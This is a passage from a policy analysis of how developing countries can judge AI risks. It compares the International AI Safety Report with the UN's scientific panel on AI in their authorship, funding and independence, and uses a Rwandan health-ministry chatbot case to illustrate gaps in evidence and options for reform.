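In both countries, a perfect framework would help much less than better detection. Better enforcement would help Country A slightly more than better testing would, but it would do almost nothing for Country B. The better investment also depends on what each improvement costs, and no country can raise any of these shares to 100%. Even so, one answer is unlikely to be right for all developing countries.

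Existing evidence does not show which kind of country is more common. Schwab and colleagues found that most AI provisions were not binding and that almost no evaluation body could act on its results, which suggests that correction is often weak. But a government that has seldom tested anything may also fail to enforce rules because it does not know what to enforce.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A donor could randomly assign regulators to four groups, funding testers in the first, enforcement staff in the second, both in the third, and neither in the fourth. The donor would then count how many unsafe systems each regulator corrected or withdrew.

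| Main obstacle | Testers only | Enforcement staff only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of testing | Many more corrections | Little change | About the same as testers only |
| Weak enforcement | More problems found, few corrected | Many more corrections | About the same as enforcement staff only |
| Both | Little change | Little change | Many more corrections |
| Something else, such as political pressure | Little change | Little change | Little change |

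To isolate the effect of compute, the donor would also have to give some testers plenty of chip time and others very little. If both groups found the same problems, a shortage of chips would not be holding testers back. The donor might run the experiment among state regulators in one large country, such as India, because differences between national courts could otherwise hide the effect of compute.

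Drafting records would be a much cheaper source of evidence. South Africa's department could publish, with its new draft, the source of each major provision and any local test or incident that led officials to change that provision. Researchers could then compare these with similar records from other countries to see whether governments with more testing capacity write different rules or mostly copy the same ones. The public could also use the records to check the draft's references.

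## How the international scientific reports are made and what they say about the divide

A ministry that can do little testing of its own can still use other people's evidence if someone collects it and judges how reliable it is. Two international groups now do this for governments, reviewing existing research without running their own tests. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a preliminary report in July 2026.

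| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN scientific panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; a separate team writes | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | The chair and 33 others | The members, with drafting help from three UN University staff |
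| Who reviews | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Mainly the members themselves |
| Who supports it | The UK government and Mila, a Canadian research institute | Germany, Japan, Spain, the Omidyar Network Fund and UN agencies |
| Who has the last word | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, none of whom has a veto |

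### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the first report in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors, and the 2026 edition had more than 100. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired all three.

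Most of these contributors did not write the report. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to a group of senior researchers, the government nominees, civil society organisations and 18 companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the report discusses, as well as Qhala in Kenya and Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. Bengio and colleagues say that the nominees gave only technical feedback and that the writers decided which comments to use.

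The UK government has more practical influence than other governments. It holds the copyright, and nine of the 14 secretariat staff in 2026 came from its AI Security Institute. The other five came from Mila, where Bengio also works. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio thanked the UK for its operational support and said it had agreed that the scientists should have complete independence.

Thirty countries nominated advisers for each of the first two editions. Rwanda's adviser was Crystal Rugege, who in 2025 was at the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali and could comment on the drafts. The 2026 edition names 29 of those countries, all except the United States.

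### How the UN chose its panel

The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed the UN panel. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the advisory body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a scientific basis. Governments accepted the proposal in September 2024 and established the panel in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote.

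The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), aims to stop any one country or employer from dominating. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

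Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates before he made his recommendations.

No country had forced a vote on creating the panel, but the United States requested one on its members. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reports that Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

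The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue that receives its reports a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, but a government that opposes regulation might reasonably expect the panel's findings to encourage some.

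Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of its Russian member. Ukraine's delegate said that this expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Tunisia, which also abstained, or from Paraguay.

American experts take part despite their government's vote. Two panel members are American, and 11 of the 34 people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report work for American institutions. But most of the leading developers are also American, and they hold much of the evidence that the panel and the report's writers cannot see. The panel has no authority to demand this evidence, and the US government, which is best placed to help, opposed the appointment of the panel's members.

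### How the panel works

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. In between, it met for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 online meetings. The co-chairs explained the process to the General Assembly in June, according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

Members formed seven working groups on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. They could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and volunteers from each group formed an editorial team. Each member could then approve or refuse the final text. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report without blocking it, but nobody refused.

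Ressa told the Assembly that reaching consensus had pushed the report towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Officials can therefore assume that a warning in the report has wide support among the panel's members, but the panel may also consider a risk serious that the report covers only briefly.

The preliminary report probably had less outside review than the Safety Report, whose writers send their drafts to outside specialists. The panel describes the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult them.

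Voluntary contributions fund the panel, and the resolution requires them to be public. The panel's report names the donors but not how much each gave. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) points out that developed countries and a few foundations still pay for many international bodies meant to serve the global South. It argues that such support should bring shared ownership as well as the donors' priorities.

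Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be public, and the report lists each member's nationality but not their employer. For example, it lists Jian Wang only under China. According to Fudan University, he founded Alibaba Cloud, part of a company that develops AI models and rents out chips, and now directs a research laboratory. His experience could be very useful to the panel, but readers need to know about it to judge the report's claims about cloud companies or open models.

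### Where the authors come from

The table below counts the people who wrote each report, including the chair and any scientific lead. It excludes nominated advisers, senior advisers, reviewers and secretariat staff. Safety Report writers are counted by the country where their listed institution has its headquarters, and UN panel members by nationality, because the UN report gives no institutions. The income groups are the World Bank's for the year to June 2026. The Bank classifies Hong Kong as a separate high-income economy.

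| | Safety Report 2024 | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN panel 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Other high-income economies | 6 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other developing economies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Independent or location unclear | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **31** | **34** | **40** |

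In each edition of the Safety Report, the only writer at an institution in a developing economy was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. None of the writers' listed institutions is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Developing countries are much better represented among the nominated advisers, who comment on a text that other people have planned and written. They made up 11 of the 29 countries named in 2026, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

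The location of a writer's institution is an imperfect guide to what the writer knows. Chinasa Okolo, co-author of *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, wrote for the 2024 and 2025 editions while at the Brookings Institution in Washington, so she counts as American in the table. She did not write for the 2026 edition.

Counting by nationality can overstate how many UN panel members work in developing countries. Seventeen of the 40 members are from developing economies, and eight are African, but some of the 17 work in rich countries. The panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, for example, while the 2025 Safety Report lists her at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. A count by institution would probably find fewer than 17 from developing economies, though still far more than the one it finds for the Safety Report.

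This difference seems to have affected what the panel discussed. Ressa told the Assembly that members from the global South argued strongly for examining AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Researchers who work in Kampala or Ouagadougou may also know of unpublished failures. However, both groups mainly review published research, so having more diverse authors cannot fully make up for studies that nobody has done.

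### The divide from one report to the next

The 2024 interim report had a section of about a page called "Global AI divide". The 2025 report had about four pages on the subject under a narrower title, "Global AI R&D divide" (research and development), and concluded that attempts to close the gap had not succeeded.

The 2024 and 2025 editions each covered six "systemic" risks, including the divide, market concentration and harm to the environment. The 2026 edition covers two: effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy. It still reports how unevenly people use AI, but has no section on which countries can build it.

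Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they did this mainly because uncertainty about these risks is high, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN panel's. Their examples of dropped subjects are bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but not the divide.

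Dividing the work between the two groups makes sense, but the panel had not yet met when the 2026 edition came out in February, and it published nothing for another five months. Governments that wanted a current international review of the divide had to wait or use the 2025 edition.

The UN panel argues in section 2.4 of its report that the divide is about a country's capacity to influence how AI develops as well as its access to AI. It adds that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. An earlier section reports that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies developed 91% of notable models that year.

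The panel also lists things that might help:

- programmes to keep talented people, and doctorates shared between universities in different countries
- cheaper access to models, and compute credits for local developers
- national or regional AI safety institutes, and technical secondments for regulators
- coalitions that pool data, money, compute, energy and talent

The list does not compare what these measures cost or how well they work, so a ministry that could afford either ten testers or a small group of chips could not use it to choose between them.

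Some of the section's claims about compute also have weak support. The panel writes that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security, but it cites no study that tests this claim. The nearest citation is to a study by the Oxford researchers who mapped cloud regions, and the panel uses it for a different point, that the market in national AI infrastructure is growing.

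The panel warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing influence over AI rules. It bases this on a review of AI literacy policies in the global South, which is an odd basis for a claim about chips and testing. The warning may well be right, and many governments believe it, but it does not prove that buying chips would give a country more influence.

The panel also observes that standard measures of a country's capacity count inputs, such as investments, training programmes and institutions, but do not show whether people have become more capable or whether conditions let them use their skills. A new safety institute would count as progress by these measures even if it never tested a model.

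The panel's examples of evidence gaps include whether governance instruments work in practice, but not whether more compute makes a government better at judging AI risks. Much of the case for national compute as a governance tool depends on the answer to the second question.

### How independent the two reports are

Besides Bengio, at least four other panel members have worked on the Safety Report: Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025.

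The UN report also cites the 2026 Safety Report at least six times. The panel drew on it for its account of the evidence dilemma and for its statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, Ressa replied that members had relied on that report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks.

Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of getting a particular question wrong. If the authors work independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the panel adopts the Safety Report's answer, the chance is 10%, and the second report adds no confidence.

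The panel had good reason to use the Safety Report, because the panel had only about three months and dozens of experts had already reviewed much of the same research. Thirty-five panel members had no listed role in any edition of the report, and they could object to anything they thought was wrong. The overlap in sources matters less for the divide, because section 2.4 does not cite the Safety Report and relies mostly on academic papers and on UN and OECD publications.

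### What the reports leave to governments

Neither the panel nor the Safety Report recommends specific policies. The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Safety Report follows a similar rule. Bengio told the Assembly that a panel making recommendations would quickly become politicised and find it harder to keep to the evidence.

Many developing countries wanted the panel to make recommendations. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering to widen access to technology and infrastructure, and how countries could pay for it. Kenya and the Philippines also hoped for recommendations. But India wanted the panel to avoid prescribing policy and to give the opportunities of AI as much attention as its risks.

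Governments also disagreed about what kind of help matters most. Uganda asked the panel to highlight developing countries' lack of the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Bangladesh emphasised access to compute, data, skills and technology. Britain wanted a focus on scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". The panel could help settle this, without telling governments what to do, by reviewing whether governments that received chips learned more about AI than those that received testers.

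The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, though the panel does cover cyberattacks by criminals and other non-state groups. This limit makes its account of the divide incomplete, because the panel says countries need compute partly for national security but cannot examine the military side of that need.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the panel also plans to publish shorter thematic briefs as issues arise. Its July report gives examples of subjects for these briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and how well governance instruments work. None is specifically about compute or testing capacity, although a brief on governance instruments could examine whether regulators have the staff and equipment to use them.

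The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference before then. It could do so during the session that begins in September 2027, only a few months after the panel is due to present its first full report.

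## Whether scientific reports reduce the disadvantage

Anyone can download the two international reports, so an official in Kigali can read the same review of the evidence as an official in Washington. It is harder to establish whether this helps the official in Kigali judge AI. For that to happen, the reports have to cover the question facing the official's ministry, and the ministry has to trust the answer and have staff who can act on it. Research on earlier scientific assessments, mostly of environmental problems, gives some idea of when these conditions are met.

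### What a shared review saves

The United Nations panel's report has more than 380 numbered references, a few of them repeated. If an official needed two hours to find, read and assess each one, the task would take about 760 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. If all 55 members of the African Union did this separately, they would together need about 25 working years to review the same papers. The Safety Report cites more than 700 sources, so it would take each member longer.

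Scientific reports also give a ministry information that its suppliers did not write. A company selling a medical chatbot might point out that AI has diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors. Bengio and colleagues confirm that this has happened in some simulated settings, but that the systems lack the reliability and consistency needed in real clinics. An official who has read this can ask the company for results from real clinics.

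Governments may distrust each other as much as they distrust companies. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) note in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that scholars of international relations have been especially doubtful about the influence of science. One reason is that officials tend to suspect other governments of using information to gain an advantage. A report by American, Chinese and African scientists is harder to dismiss on those grounds than one from a single government.

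People who help write an assessment also learn from the work, and can take what they learn back to their own countries. So far, few developing countries benefit in this way, because the UN panel's members come from only 16 of them. Neither Rwanda nor Kenya has a member.

### When governments use assessments

Clark and colleagues led a research programme that compared assessments of climate change, water, biodiversity and other environmental problems. They wanted to know why some assessments changed policy while others had little visible effect. At first they expected the answer to lie in the reports and in how institutions made them scientifically believable. They concluded that users had to see an assessment as having three qualities:

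- **Salience:** the information is relevant to a decision the user has to make.
- **Credibility:** the data, methods and conclusions are scientifically sound.
- **Legitimacy:** the process was fair and took account of the concerns of the people affected.

An assessment seemed to need enough of all three to have influence, though having them did not guarantee influence. Different users can also judge the same report differently. A cybersecurity agency in London may find the Safety Report's chapter on cyberattacks highly relevant, while a health ministry in Kigali that trusts the authors just as much may have little use for it.

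Improving a scientific report in one way can weaken it in another. If the UN panel consulted every government before publishing, more governments might consider the process fair, but the findings would be older by the time they appeared. Adding more company scientists could improve the technical detail but make some readers doubt the report's independence.

Clark and colleagues also came to see an assessment as a social process, of which the report is only one visible part. Scientists and officials influence each other as they choose questions, argue over data and explain results. This makes it important to involve officials early and help them build the skills to understand and contribute to an assessment.

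According to *Volcano alert level systems*, David Cash and colleagues used more than 30 case studies in their work on these three qualities. But Clark and colleagues say they chose their own cases to explore ideas rather than test hypotheses. The reasoning may also be circular, because officials who have already used a report may be more inclined to call it relevant and fair. A stronger test would be to ask officials for their opinions of the report before they make a decision, then check what they did.

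Some of the cases suggest that politics can matter more than the design of an assessment. Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, not because the assessments did. A better AI report might therefore have no effect in a country whose government has no interest in regulating AI, and a mediocre one could be influential after a scandal. Liliana Andonova, however, attributed different responses in Poland and Bulgaria to differences in how the assessments were carried out.

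### The climate panel and India

Danish notes that some commentators have compared the UN's AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC has a much longer record, including in developing countries.

In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, Frank Biermann concludes that international environmental assessments had a limited influence on policy in India. He gives three main reasons: global environmental problems were low on India's national agenda, the country lacked independent research capacity on them, and too few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. His remedies include involving more of these experts, strengthening research in developing countries and paying more attention to those countries' social and economic conditions. He also favours ongoing bodies that can adapt, such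 as the IPCC, over one-off reports.

The study covers one large country in the early decades of climate policy, so it cannot show how much each obstacle mattered elsewhere. The first obstacle applies less to AI in India today, since the country hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. The second may still apply to AI in many smaller countries, where few people could check an international finding against local evidence.

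The IPCC has since drawn more of its authors from developing countries. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that about 30% of authors for the Fifth Assessment would come from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist countries). The share for the current, seventh cycle is 51%, according to IPCC (2025). The IPCC also says that its report on land was its first with more authors from developing countries than developed ones, and that its coming report on cities has a similar share.

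| IPCC report | Experts appointed | Share from developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment | – | About 30%, including economies in transition |
| Land | 107 | 53% |
| Seventh Assessment | 664 | 51%, including economies in transition |
| Cities | 97 | 54.6%, including economies in transition |

The 664 experts come from 111 countries, and the IPCC chose them from 3,771 nominees. The total includes review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* found an equal split between citizens of the global North and South. Britain has 59 authors and the United States 55, so the two still supply about a sixth of the total.

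About 340 of the current IPCC experts come from developing countries or economies in transition, compared with 17 UN panel members from developing economies. The percentages are fairly close, but the IPCC gives far more people experience of working on an assessment. These figures do not show whether the IPCC now has more influence in those countries. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Biermann's study in India and elsewhere, and separate the effect of having more authors from the effect of climate change becoming a bigger political issue.

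Climate science also differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison. Independent scientists can measure temperature and rainfall without oil companies' cooperation, but AI developers control much of the evidence about their models. Two versions of a chatbot may give different medical advice, whereas two thermometers in the same place should agree. Climate assessments can also take too long to be a good model for AI. The IPCC decided to produce its cities report nine years before it chose the authors, and a report on AI planned nine years ago would have missed chatbots.

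### One question from a health ministry

Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wants to know whether nurses should use a Kinyarwanda chatbot for advice about sick children. The table breaks this into smaller questions and compares the information in the two 2026 reports on each.

| What the ministry needs to know | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations panel | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
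| Does the chatbot work as well in Kinyarwanda as in English? | Probably not; a test in 83 languages found worse results where digital text is scarce | Most languages get poor service, and translation errors can threaten lives | How this model performs in Kinyarwanda |
| How often is its advice harmful? | One study found potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions | Studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions about mental health | The rate for nurses asking about children |
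| Could it help patients? | It can do well in simulations but is not reliable enough for real clinics | Health workers in Rwanda liked a similar tool, and Kenyan studies in English found better outcomes | Whether Rwandan children recover more often |
| What would make it safer? | A limited pilot, and answers drawn from a checked database | Local testing, limits on its use, and links to existing referral systems | Which test to require and what result is good enough |
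| Will it stay safe? | Some failures appear only in real use | Monitoring after release, for which no common privacy standard exists | Whether the supplier will share records and announce updates |

The most useful finding for the ministry is the UN panel's judgment that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, limited and tested them for the local language and culture. An official who had planned to approve the chatbot because it did well in English has a good reason to wait for a local test. The panel also finds that tools built for one medical task are easier to govern than general-purpose chatbots, so the ministry might ask suppliers for a narrower product.

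The numbers are much less useful. The nurse in the earlier example asks 5,000 questions a year. She would receive 950 harmful answers if the rate were 19%, 450 if it were 9%, and five if it were the 1 in 1,000 used in that example. The two published rates, 19% and 9%, come from different uses of AI, and the ministry cannot tell from them which of the three rates is closest to the true one in Rwanda.

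A fairly small test of 500 different Kinyarwanda questions could rule out the worst possibilities. The ministry should expect about 95 harmful answers at the highest rate, 45 at the middle rate and probably none or one at the lowest. The reports help because officials can learn from them that this test is worth doing. But the ministry still needs clinicians to write the questions, Kinyarwanda speakers to check the answers, and a supplier that allows the test.

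Bengio and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy when it works alone does not reliably predict how well a person will do with its help. Nurses might catch some of the chatbot's mistakes, or they might trust it and abandon a correct judgement of their own. The ministry should therefore test nurses with and without the chatbot, as well as scoring the chatbot's answers.

### Evidence from other places

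The UN panel says the evidence on AI's economic effects is skewed towards high-income, English-language settings, large firms and formal jobs. It warns that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

Findings on how AI affects work can differ greatly even between rich countries. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other work, according to research the panel cites, while Danish studies found almost no effect on jobs or wages. Results from either country are therefore unlikely to be a good guide to Rwanda, where many people farm or work informally.

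Benchmarks can make the imbalance worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that the ones developers use focus heavily on English. Developers can therefore raise their published scores without improving their models in other languages. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Combining more studies does not necessarily help. Suppose a review covers 20 equally large studies, 18 in English and two in African languages. If models fail 2% of the time in English and 20% of the time in the African languages, the average failure rate is 3.8%. Adding 100 more English studies lowers it to 2.3%. The review then has six times as much evidence, but its average is further from the 20% that matters to an African ministry.

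A careful review would report the two groups separately, and both international reports warn about differences between languages. Some findings also apply widely. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and the UN panel notes that patients benefited because an existing care network could treat them. Rwanda can learn from this, without repeating the Indian study, that a screening tool is of little use to patients who cannot get treatment.

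### Delay, secrecy and disagreement

The 2026 Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025. An official who consults it in December 2026 is therefore relying on research that is at least a year old. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks in a report become outdated by a factor of:

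growth since the evidence = 2^(months of delay / months to double)

Bengio and colleagues reported that the best AI systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people a little over two hours. A year later, agents could complete tasks about 3.3 to 8 times as long at the same success rate, or roughly 7 to 16 hours. Bengio and colleagues also listed projects lasting several days among the things AI could not do independently, but it is no longer safe to assume that this is still true.

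The UN panel's figures on AI performance run to about May 2026. The same formula gives growth of 2 to 3.4 times by December, so publishing more often would help considerably. Delay matters less for findings about people and institutions, such as the need for follow-up care, and for a clinic that keeps using the same downloaded model.

Publishing reports faster does less to overcome company secrecy. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use internally and have not released. They accept that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets. A review can still identify the missing information so that a ministry knows what to ask a supplier for before signing a contract, though a country with a small market may not get answers.

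Experts disagree on some subjects. The UN panel cites some estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years and others that it will make economies 5–7% larger in that time. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to need attention. They trace this dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Officials cannot settle the dispute, but they can watch for new evidence on each point and be sceptical of suppliers who present one side as settled.

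The last obstacle is a shortage of staff. The country in the earlier example has good courts but almost no testers. If the reports help it write rules that cover 90% of harm instead of 80%, the share of harm prevented rises only from 3.6% to about 4.1%, because the country still has almost nobody to find the problems.

### Signs of use

A scientific report can influence a government without appearing in any law, and a citation in a law doesn't show that anyone in the government has read the report. Clark and colleagues therefore looked beyond policies to changes in who took part in a debate, what they believed and how they described the problem. They also warn that influence can be indirect and take years.

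The UN panel's report is too new to have shaped most existing rules. The Brazilian, Vietnamese, Kenyan, Indian and South African texts described earlier all appeared before July 2026. South Africa's new draft policy, due no earlier than March 2027, will be an early test of whether officials use the panel's findings. The Safety Report has had longer to influence governments, since its interim version came out in May 2024.

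There are some signs of political interest. India's technology minister wrote in his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that one of its purposes is to help governments and others shape national strategies. The broad agreement at July's Global Dialogue about gaps in compute, data and skills matches the UN panel's report, but many governments already held this view. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) shows that governments had only five days between the report's release and the meeting. That is little time for a small ministry to study the report and change its position.

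Comparing drafts would provide better evidence. If South Africa added a requirement to test medical AI in local languages, researchers could check whether it was in the withdrawn version and ask the officials responsible where the idea came from. They would also need to look at similar countries whose officials had not used the report, because something else, such as a news story about a harmful chatbot, could lead to the same change.

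### How reports could widen the gap

A free report may help rich countries more than poor ones. Suppose it contains ten findings that any health ministry could use. A government with engineers, lawyers and a large market acts on six of them, while a government with two overworked officials acts on one. Both countries are better off, but the gap between them has grown.

This matters most when the two governments compete or negotiate. At a meeting on technical standards, the better-staffed delegation can arrive with test results and a draft text based on the report, while the other may have had time to read only the summary. It matters less to a Rwandan patient, who benefits if the ministry uses even one finding to prevent a dangerous mistake.

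Rich countries may also have more influence over which questions a scientific report addresses. An accurate report can still serve some countries poorly because of what it leaves out or which methods it accepts as evidence. The 2026 Safety Report's focus on risks at the frontier of AI is more useful to a government that can test frontier models than to one choosing a small medical chatbot. Okolo and Raji argue that developing countries need a significant role in starting international efforts, not just an invitation to sign finished agreements. By the same reasoning, they need a significant role in choosing what a scientific report will cover.

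Neither argument is a good reason to stop producing the reports. Without them, the well-staffed government could still pay its own experts to review the evidence, but the other government would probably have no review. It is more useful to ask what to add so that the other government can act on more than one finding.

### Proposals for reform

Translation is the simplest addition. It would help officials who don't read English well, and local doctors and journalists who might notice mistakes in government policy. But translating either report into Kinyarwanda would not add any evidence about Kinyarwanda chatbots.

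Regional briefs could make the findings more relevant. If four specialists each earned $50,000 a year, ten countries could share them for $20,000 each, less than half the cost of each hiring its own. Okolo and Raji describe a proposed intergovernmental AI council for Latin America that would strengthen regional capacity and align national policies, and suggest that Pacific island states could also work together. Regional bodies like these could explain what international findings mean for local laws, languages and hospitals.

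This approach has some precedent in work with satellite data. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional centres that help governments use satellite observations to manage water. Basing the centres in respected regional institutions made them more legitimate, working with leading scientists made them credible, and designing services with users made them relevant. Some local partners also found regional or national money to continue after donors left. AI centres would face the added difficulty of needing access to models that private companies control.

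Fellowships could let officials from developing countries spend a year with the writers of a report. The officials would learn how to judge a study, and the writers would hear which questions matter in a clinic or a regulator's office. Twenty fellows at $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year. The main danger is that a company or foreign institute hires the fellows afterwards, so each should have a government job to return to.

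Only new local data and tests can supply the missing evidence, but countries could share much of the work. For example, one team could write 500 medical questions, and clinicians in each country could translate them and adjust the answers to national guidelines. If the countries published their results in the same format, the UN panel could compare them in its next report. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed to include them properly in AI systems, so language need not prevent many countries from starting.

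Danish made a broader set of proposals in April 2026, three months before the UN panel reported. The South Centre published them, but they represent his own views. He asked the panel to concentrate on three areas:

- **Economic and social effects:** how much value AI companies take from developing countries' data, who gains from AI, and which workers and communities bear the costs.
- **Access and benefits:** how access to AI, especially frontier models, is changing, how countries can pay for infrastructure, and whether existing ways of sharing AI's benefits work.
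- **Fragmented governance:** which international bodies discuss AI rules, where their work overlaps or conflicts, and whether they represent developing countries' priorities.

The panel has started on the third. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and named many of the forums where governments, scientists and companies meet. It considers these forums too partial and irregular. Its July report does not estimate the value of developing countries' data, which would be difficult because companies rarely pay for such data separately or reveal how much each source improves a model.

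Some of Danish's other requests fit the panel's mandate less well. He wants the panel to advocate for funding and training so that developing countries can take part in international meetings, and to guide these countries in building their own AI capacity. The panel could stay within its mandate by comparing the costs and results of different programmes and leaving governments to choose between them.

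Danish's request to track access to frontier models could be especially useful to regulators. He is mainly concerned with who can use AI and benefit from it, and he does not propose shared testing. But the panel could extend that study to record which governments can test models before release, what access developers give them and whether they may publish the results. A small country that was refused access could then see what others had obtained.

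Governments can propose these subjects to the panel themselves. The panel has said it will take account of the Global Dialogue and is ready to accept new tasks from UN member states. Rwanda, Kenya and their neighbours could use the next meeting, in May 2027, to ask for a brief on medical chatbots in African languages. The panel would have more to review if those countries had already started testing the chatbots in their clinics.
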